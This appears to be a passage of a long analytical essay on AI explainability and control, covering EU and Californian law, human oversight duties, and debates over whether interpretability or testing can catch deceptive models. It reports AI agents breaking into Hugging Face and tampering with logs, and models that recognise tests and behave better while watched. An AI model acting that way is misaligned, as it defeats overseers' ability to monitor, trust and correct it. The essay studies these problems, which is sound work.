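If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance by law, as Austria had done by generally denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

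This is a sensible answer to secrecy, but it helps less with the opacity that comes from machine learning. The expert in CK's case expected to learn something from the formula, but a judge who received a neural network's weights in confidence would still need someone to run experiments on the network.

### Would a feature attribution be enough?

Suppose the bank sends the applicant a letter saying that income contributed 0.30 to her risk score and debt contributed 0.20. The letter is short and fairly easy to read, but it probably fails the Dun & Bradstreet standard in other ways.

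The applicant cannot reliably learn from the SHAP shares in the letter which data the model used, since SHAP can give a share of zero to an input that determined the result. The shares also depend on a comparison group that the letter omits. Most importantly, she cannot learn from them whether a higher income would have lowered her risk, so they are little help in contesting the refusal. If the standard requires an account of what the model "actually" did, an attribution that nobody has tested against the model is unlikely to meet it.

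A counterfactual is better on the last point. But a letter that said only "you would have succeeded with €5,000 more income" could leave out the model's use of her postcode. The safest letter would therefore list all the data the model used, describe the main rules for turning a score into a refusal, and give several tested changes that would have led to approval. An attribution could supplement this if the letter named the comparison group.

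Even that letter would describe how the model behaves near one case more than the procedure it follows. It is uncertain whether a court would accept such a letter for a large neural network, because the judgment leaves that assessment to national courts. A bank that used a readable scorecard would face much less uncertainty, because it could explain the rule it had actually applied.

### What does the AI Act add?

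The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it, but a bank that builds and uses its own model is both.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | To whom | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Company making the automated decision | Applicant | Meaningful information about the logic | May 2018 |
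| GDPR, Article 22 | Company making the automated decision | Applicant | Human intervention and a chance to contest | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system the deployer can interpret, with instructions | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Deployer and its overseers | A system that people can oversee | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Applicant | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with doubts |

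*Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply clear instructions, but the article gives the applicant nothing directly.

Article 14 concerns human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that its particular concern is the risks that persist after a company has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and cybersecurity. According to the text that the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal publish, the provider must supply the system in such a way that an overseer can:

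- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This matters for the applicant on parental leave, because the front-desk employee who understands her case has no authority over a red light. The requirement on automation bias is weaker, because the bank could arguably meet it by warning its analysts. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory model despite warnings.

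Article 86 gives the applicant her own right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if they significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so its main use may be in yellow-light cases that fall outside the GDPR. The preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on AI output, whereas the GDPR says "solely". An AlgoSoc opinion piece questions how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but argues that it can still be useful.

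The analyst may struggle to give this explanation honestly. She has to describe the AI's role in her decision, and people who have seen a score often can't tell how much it influenced them.

### When do the duties apply?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main ones because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as loan models, and from 2 August 2028 to systems classed as high-risk because they are part of regulated products.

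Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether the applicant can use Article 86 before then.

She may also have to wait much longer. Under the amended transitional rules, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would exempt a loan model installed in 2026 from Article 86, as well as Articles 13 and 14, as long as the bank did not significantly change its design. A supplier could even keep selling the unchanged model to other banks. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the Omnibus sets no such deadline for private companies. The rule avoids disrupting existing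 businesses, but it gives them a reason to keep old models that nobody can explain. The applicant's GDPR rights do not depend on any of these dates.

### Can a fast agent meet Article 14?

Article 14 would not cover most uses of the coding agent, because the Act classifies systems largely by purpose, and writing ordinary business software is not on the high-risk list. An agent that ran safety equipment for an electricity grid would count as high-risk. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess whether systems comply.

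Suppose the grid agent takes one action per second and its overseer needs two minutes to understand an alert. The agent will take another 120 actions in that time. If the law required the overseer to approve each action, nobody could use such an agent at full speed.

Article 14 does not go that far. DLA Piper explains that oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A provider could limit what the agent can reach, hold irreversible actions until a person approves them, and have software pause the agent as soon as it crosses a set boundary. These measures would give the overseer time to override or stop the agent.

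Meeting the "safe state" requirement takes careful engineering. Halting an agent halfway through reconfiguring a power grid could be more dangerous than letting it finish, so the provider has to design and test a way for the agent to back out of a task partway through.

Understanding the agent is harder than stopping or overriding it. An overseer can count its commands, but she may need to know its goal to interpret them correctly. Its written reasoning may not reveal that goal, and she could not read all of it anyway. She would probably rely on another model to select what she sees, and Article 14 does not specify whether that counts as monitoring the system. A provider can therefore meet the requirements on stopping and overriding much more convincingly than those on understanding, at least for an agent with tightly limited access.

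### Which rules address loss of control?

The EU rules closest to this problem cover general-purpose models, which power most agents. According to Reed Smith, enforcement of these rules began on 2 August 2026. The code of practice, which covers loss of control, has limited legal force, and according to the Omnibus, companies that follow it are not presumed to comply with the AI Act.

The Omnibus also strengthens the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. For systems under its direct supervision, the office can order companies to provide access and explanations, inspect their premises and make them keep relevant documents. A company that refuses an inspection or gives incomplete answers can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. These explanations can be far more technical than a letter to a loan applicant, and the office can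 bring in its own experts to examine them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with loss of control more explicitly. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

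The Hugging Face breach shows how narrow the reporting duty is. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and the breach caused neither. A model's use of deception to defeat its developer's monitoring can also count, but only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tampered with logs, but they were taking a hacking test and the resulting risk is debatable. The AI Act largely exempts testing before a system reaches the market.

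South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, combines both purposes in one law. It treats loan screening as "high-impact" AI, which requires human supervision and a plan for explaining the system's results and main criteria as far as technically feasible. Developers of models above a computing threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. The phrase "technically feasible" makes the explanation duty easier to meet than the Dun & Bradstreet standard, under which a system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. Fines are also low, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

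US federal measures are voluntary so far. They include the outside auditing commitments that companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Outside auditors might have questioned OpenAI's decision to continue its evaluation after the June alert.

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* mentions a stricter California proposal to require real-time monitoring and human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure. Under that rule, the grid agent would either take far fewer actions or act on approvals that nobody had time to think about.

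### Can a duty to provide oversight make things worse?

Critics such as Ben Green argue that laws requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. Htin, an AI governance lawyer, adds that laws require someone to be present but do not ensure that the person can oversee the system. In a 2016 experiment he cites, every participant in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier and a safe route was clearly marked.

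The reviewer may then become what Htin calls a "liability sponge". Social workers who use predictive programs in child welfare cases face this problem. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override a program and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow the program and it discriminates.

The EDPS gives an example of oversight without power. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no authority to change how the algorithm was used.

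One reply is that the AI Act requires accuracy, testing and risk management as well as human oversight, so a company cannot rely on a reviewer alone. The Act puts the duties of Article 14 on the provider instead of the overseer, and it requires overseers to have real authority. The advisory group on school grades would have failed that requirement, so the example supports enforcing such a rule more than abolishing it. And without any reviewer, the applicant on parental leave could not explain her circumstances to anyone.

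This reply is persuasive about the text of the Act, but the critics are mainly concerned with how the Act works in practice. Authorities can easily check whether a bank has appointed and trained an overseer, but they need an experiment to find out whether she catches errors.

Htin's own solution relies on negligence law. Under a well-known formula from US courts, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

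$B < P \times L$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose that a human check costs €5 per application, and that one application in 500 would otherwise end in a wrongful refusal costing the applicant €3,000. The expected loss is €6, so the bank should pay for the check. But this assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If she catches half, the check prevents only €3 of loss and is no longer worth its cost. Poor oversight can thus weaken the case for requiring oversight, and money spent on improving the model or the reviewer's working conditions might prevent more harm.

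Htin would make companies design the reviewer's job around human limits, train her on the system's failures, and show her when the model is uncertain. He would also presume a developer was negligent if its system caused harm that nobody could explain, unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This presumption has the advantage of putting the burden of opacity on the developer instead of the victim.

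Two parts of the proposal are less convincing. Htin would require lenders to show reviewers saliency maps of the data that the model prioritises, but these maps can misrepresent how the model reached its decision, and even accurate ones may not stop people from following a biased model. His defence for developers depends heavily on documents, and a company could follow every step of a standard and still release a dangerous system. Critics see much the same weakness in appointing a human overseer.

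## Must an AI system be understood to be controlled?

A provider can make a fast agent easy to stop without making it easy to understand. How much this matters depends on whether people need to understand a system to control it, and well-informed researchers disagree about that.

Hardly anyone claims that understanding a system is enough to control it, since drivers can lose control of cars that engineers understand completely. Understanding is not always necessary either, because AlphaFold is easy to control although nobody can interpret its weights. The main dispute is about how much people need to understand about capable agents to control them.

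Control theory gives a partial answer. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists a theorem that a controller can reduce its uncertainty about a system's state using only the information it has observed. Suppose the coding agent can go wrong in eight equally likely ways, each needing a different repair. The engineer needs $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information to choose the right repair every time. If she only wants to stop the agent, one button works in all eight cases, so she needs at most 1 bit to tell her whether anything is wrong. Correcting an agent therefore takes more knowledge than stopping it, but she may be able to get all of this information by watching what the agent does.

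According to another result, the good regulator theorem, the simplest optimal controller must in effect contain a model of what it controls. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that this applies only to optimal control, and a controller can be good enough without being optimal. Neither theorem shows that people have to understand a network's internal workings.

### The case for looking inside

The best-known case for interpretability is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He argues that many of the risks of AI come from opacity. Developers who cannot see how a model works cannot predict its harmful behaviour well, so they struggle to rule it out. Outside tests are especially weak against deception, because a deceptive model will give misleading answers. He compares relying on such tests to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are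 terrorists, which may reveal something but is unreliable.

His most careful argument draws on how developers test ordinary models. They keep some data out of training and test the model on it, since a model can do well on its training data without having learned anything general. Similarly, training a model to behave well may produce one that only appears aligned. Examining the model's internals would provide independent evidence of whether it is aligned, as long as the examination played no part in training. Developers therefore should not train models to pass the examination, or consult it too often when deciding what to change.

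Suppose a scan detects 90% of deceptive models. A developer who scans one such model has a 10% chance of missing the problem. Now suppose the developer retrains the model each time the scan flags it, and every new version is still deceptive. If the scans err independently, the chance that at least one of the first five versions passes is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%, even if no model has learned to fool the scan.

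Amodei writes that people will have to "see inside AI models much more clearly" to deal with these risks. He comes close to saying that understanding is necessary, but he is writing about confidence that a model is safe, and he treats progress as a matter of degree. He also admits that researchers who knew every circuit in a model would still have to work out how to use that knowledge. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so Anthropic had probably found no more than 3% of the medium-sized model's features. He still bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years.

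He also gives a political reason. He thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous, and that companies are very unlikely to slow down without such evidence.

### Progress that waits for monitoring

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to unfamiliar situations. He says they probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face illustrate the difficulty, because they followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

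Without a theory, developers have to find out by experiment whether their alignment methods work. Pachocki therefore thinks that, for now, being able to check these methods is arguably more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI has mainly checked them by reading models' written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

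He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wants widely mandated safety standards that developers must meet before they continue, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them. Until those exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He thinks the strongest argument for moving quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI.

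This is more convincing as advice than as a forecast, because poor monitoring delays progress only if developers agree to wait. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after the Hugging Face breach, but it released Astra knowing it was harder to monitor. In 2025, Amodei doubted that companies would slow down to address risks, even in democratic countries, because AI can make so much money.

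Pachocki's argument also doesn't require a full explanation of the model. Any reliable evidence of what a model would do could justify more confidence, whether it came from its written reasoning, activations or behaviour.

### The case for relying on tests

People already depend on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for about half a century and are still unsure why it works. A randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing how.

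Trusting an explanation over a trial has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Trials showed that they were wrong. On this view, a hospital that rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic programs because it is harder to explain will miss diseases it could have caught.

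The comparison with drugs supports relying on testing only if the testing is fairly strict. Regulators approve a drug for particular uses, and a hospital would likewise have to test a program on the decision it would be used for. One neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This matched the hospital records, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care could have denied these patients the treatment that was keeping them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Someone who trusts testing would say that the network predicted deaths well under existing care, but should not have been used to decide who needed that care.

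*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. By that standard, trusting the coding agent without an explanation is much harder to justify than trusting a model that advises a loan officer.

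Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a full mechanistic explanation is probably out of reach. They think AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph of about a kilobyte, roughly a billionth of the size. If such a short explanation captured everything the model did, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. The explanation mostly omits unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

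Critics of interpretability research also point to its record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying the model Chinchilla and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. When the researchers slightly changed the task's format, those components performed worse, so the explanation was at best partial. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that such criticism overlooks real successes, including a 2013 attribution method that its inventors used to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. But a method can help developers improve a model without being reliable enough to certify that the model is safe.

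Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer studying patterns of activity across many neurons to relying on tests alone. Researchers can identify, strengthen or suppress these patterns without tracing the circuits underneath. *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* puts more weight on observation, arguing that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent's behavior is generally to run it in the exact environment where it will work. That is good advice for a loan model, but running an agent in charge of a power grid in its real environment could cause the harm that people are worried about.

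### Several imperfect layers

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), a post written in a personal capacity, he now argues that neither interpretability nor outside tests are likely to provide such safeguards for superintelligence without a major breakthrough. He thinks that people who rightly criticize the flaws of outside tests tend to excuse equally deep flaws in interpretability, such as superposition and the errors in its best tools.

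Nanda recommends using many methods together. Developers can read a model's written reasoning, or edit it so that the model appears to have concluded it is not being tested. They can put the same question to many copies of the model and look for inconsistencies, or set traps that tempt it to reveal its intentions. Methods that examine the model's internals can add evidence that is wrong in different ways from the other methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he singled out probes as a simple, boring technique that works.

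The value of an extra method depends on how well it detects the cases that the others miss. Suppose outside tests catch 90% of deceptive models and a probe catches 60% of the remainder. Together they catch

$1 - 0.1 \times 0.4 = 96\%$

Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To reach that figure here, the probe would have to catch 99% of the models that fooled the tests.

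This position is the easiest of the four to defend, partly because it claims the least. Developers still face a hard choice if all their methods together are not good enough. For superintelligence, Nanda sees three options: not creating it, relying on less advanced AI systems to find better safeguards, or deploying it without reliable safeguards and accepting the risk.

### Neither explained nor controlled

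Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that sufficiently advanced AI will be impossible to explain fully or to control. His paper *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of a lending model that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists every fact and its weight is accurate but useless. One that names only the two most important facts is readable but omits the other 98, which also contributed.

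He supports this with an argument from data compression. A useful explanation must be shorter than the model and its data while keeping everything relevant to the decision. But no method can shorten every possible message without losing information. For instance, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one. If a method shortened all eight, at least two would become the same string, and nobody could tell which original was meant. Some decisions would therefore have no shorter exact explanation. A system could avoid such decisions, but then it could not always choose the best one.

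The counting argument proves that some strings resist compression, but it does not prove that the decisions of trained models are among them. Yampolskiy also requires an explanation to be 100% accurate, far more than most people need. A refused applicant can use the fact that €5,000 more income would have changed the result, even though it omits almost everything the model computed.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes a separate argument about control. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop, and describes four ways the car could respond:

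- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order, and takes the passenger to a gym because it thinks a workout would be beneficial.

A passenger in a self-driving car is exposed to her own mistakes if the car follows her orders literally, but she loses control if it decides for her. Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both control and safety. He adds that nobody has shown that the control problem can be solved, and that partial safety is not enough when the risk is human extinction.

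The intermediate options are better than this conclusion suggests. A taxi driver who pulls over at the first safe place is still under the passenger's control in the ordinary sense. Yampolskiy is mainly concerned with a superintelligence that can improve itself, and ordinary examples may be a poor guide to such a system. However, his conclusion is stronger than the proofs support. Brcic and Yampolskiy list unexplainability as unproven, and they class the argument for uncontrollability as not fully rigorous and holding "under degenerate conditions". Their firmer conclusion is that nobody can have a 100% guarantee of security. Bridges have no such guarantee either, though a bridge collapse does not threaten everyone.

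A commenter on Nanda's post was more hopeful, suggesting that safeguards might give people an advantage over a superintelligence, just as a person can beat a much stronger chess program that starts without its queen. Others replied that a superintelligence could reason about the safeguards, or win by doing something outside the rules of the game. The chess example shows that the more intelligent side does not always win, but nobody knows how large an advantage people would need against a superintelligence.

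Some people conclude that nobody should build systems that cannot be controlled. Yampolskiy quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who saw no strong evidence that alignment is impossible but thought that a proof of impossibility would make it easier for people to agree not to build dangerous systems. Even without such a proof, someone who thinks control is possible but decades away has much the same reason to wait. A proof that perfect control is impossible would not settle whether to build these systems, because people might accept a small risk in return for large benefits.

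### Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

The comparison with medicines is weakest here. A drug cannot recognise a clinical trial and act differently, but a model may recognise a test and behave better. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $r$ when it does not suspect a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share $q$ of its tests, the testers will measure a rate of

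$(1 - q) \times r$

If a model misbehaved 8% of the time in real use but never when it recognised a test, and it recognised nine tests in ten, the developer would measure a rate of only 0.8%. If it recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero however many tests the developer ran. Normally, 3,000 tests without misbehaviour would suggest a true rate below about 0.1%. If the model recognised 90% of them, only 300 would be informative, and the upper limit would rise to about 1%.

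Researchers have found signs that leading models can recognize a test without saying so, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in tests when Anthropic suppressed this awareness. This supports Amodei's position, because the awareness's effect on behavior would have been hard to detect from outside the model. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that sparse autoencoders were no better at suppressing the awareness than a simpler steering method. A little insight into the model's internals was enough to expose a misleading test, which fits Nanda's position best.

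Someone who trusts testing should reconsider if models kept passing realistic tests and then misbehaving in use, especially if checks of the models' internals had shown signs of the problem beforehand. Someone who agrees with Amodei should become less confident if tests correctly predicted misbehaviour over several generations of models that could not tell the tests from ordinary work. Nanda's position depends on how many failures each method finds that the others miss. If one method found nearly all the failures, there would be little reason to maintain the rest.

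Yampolskiy's argument is about AI systems far more capable than today's, so good results from today's models are only weak evidence against it. Stronger evidence would be people keeping control of systems that were trying to evade them, even as those systems became much more capable than their overseers. In the games that Engels and colleagues ran, oversight instead became less likely to succeed as the capability gap between overseer and system grew.

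### Do partial explanations give false confidence?

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT. The researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and saw a convincing pattern. The pattern disappeared when they used a different set of texts, so a conclusion based only on the first set would have been wrong.

The risk is greatest when someone wants to show that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive. Nobody knows how much of a model researchers would have to understand to show this. One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid the problem by building a new program from that part and leaving out the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for roughly 20% to 50% of the small parts they cover. Another objection was that harmful behaviour might emerge from a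 combination of parts that each look harmless.

Tests can also create false confidence, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score showed, so it would be unfair to reject explanations merely because they are sometimes wrong. A better comparison is how often each method leads people to approve an unsafe model.

The auditing games with hidden objectives do not yet provide this figure, because they mainly measure how often auditors find a fault. An auditor who finds nothing and says the search was inconclusive does less harm than one who declares the model safe. Researchers could add models without planted faults and ask auditors how confident they are in each verdict. If auditors were 95% confident that each of 200 models was safe, about 10 of those models should turn out unsafe. If 60 were unsafe, the tools would be giving auditors false confidence.

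A result like that should trouble Amodei, who hopes for a scan that developers can use to decide whether to release a model. Consistently accurate verdicts would count against Hendrycks and Hiscott's pessimism about mechanistic methods. People who rely on tests should accept an explanation if it helps them predict a model's behaviour in new situations better than its test record does. People who favour layered safeguards need to know whether reviewers who see an explanation become less careful with their other checks, as people in experiments on AI advice often did, because adding a layer could then reduce safety.

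Yampolskiy expects advanced systems to be able to tailor believable lies to the person asking. He would have reason to be less pessimistic if auditors could reliably catch false explanations from systems more capable than they are. If auditors increasingly failed at this, the other three positions would become harder to defend.

### Do machines face a higher standard than people?

Critics of explanation requirements complain of a double standard. People cannot say how they recognise a face, and Yampolskiy cites experiments in which split-brain patients made up reasons for what they had just done. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that drivers often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the one next to it. A human underwriter might sincerely cite an applicant's income when the applicant's accent had influenced her more. The GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic of an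 automated decision, but not of one the underwriter makes alone.

If an explanation is meant to check a decision, the bank can check the model more easily than it can check the underwriter. It can run a thousand applications through the model twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the results. An underwriter given the same test would get tired, notice the repetition and perhaps change her behaviour. It is therefore hard to justify demanding an exact account of the loan model's internal calculation while accepting whatever reason the underwriter gives.

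There are still good reasons to hold machines to stricter standards than people. A fault in the bank's model affects every applicant, whereas a prejudiced underwriter affects only the files on her desk. The bank can also question the underwriter and hold her responsible. Pachocki adds that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so people cannot assume it will apply human principles to new situations as a person would. These differences are at least as much a reason to test a model on unusual cases and limit its reach as to explain it.

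Organisations also control their staff without examining anyone's brain. They limit access, require two signatures for large payments, audit accounts and dismiss people who break the rules. But these methods work partly because employees are about as capable as the people who check on them, and because they fear the consequences of being caught. An AI agent that can work much faster than its overseers and run as a thousand copies may not meet either condition.

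Researchers could test the double standard by giving underwriters and a loan model pairs of applications that differ in one fact, then checking whose stated reasons better predict which decisions change. If the model's explanations did at least as well, people who want to look inside lending models would need a reason other than that humans explain themselves better, such as the number of people affected. If the underwriters' reasons did much better, human opacity would be a much weaker defense of unexplained models.

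For agents, the more important evidence is whether ordinary workplace controls keep working as the agents become more capable. If limited access and a second approval still contained them, that would support relying on testing and layered safeguards rather than requiring developers to understand each model first. If agents regularly got around these controls and checks of the models' internals gave early warning, Amodei's case would be stronger. Repeated failures that no method detected in time would support Yampolskiy's position and strengthen the case for not building more capable agents.
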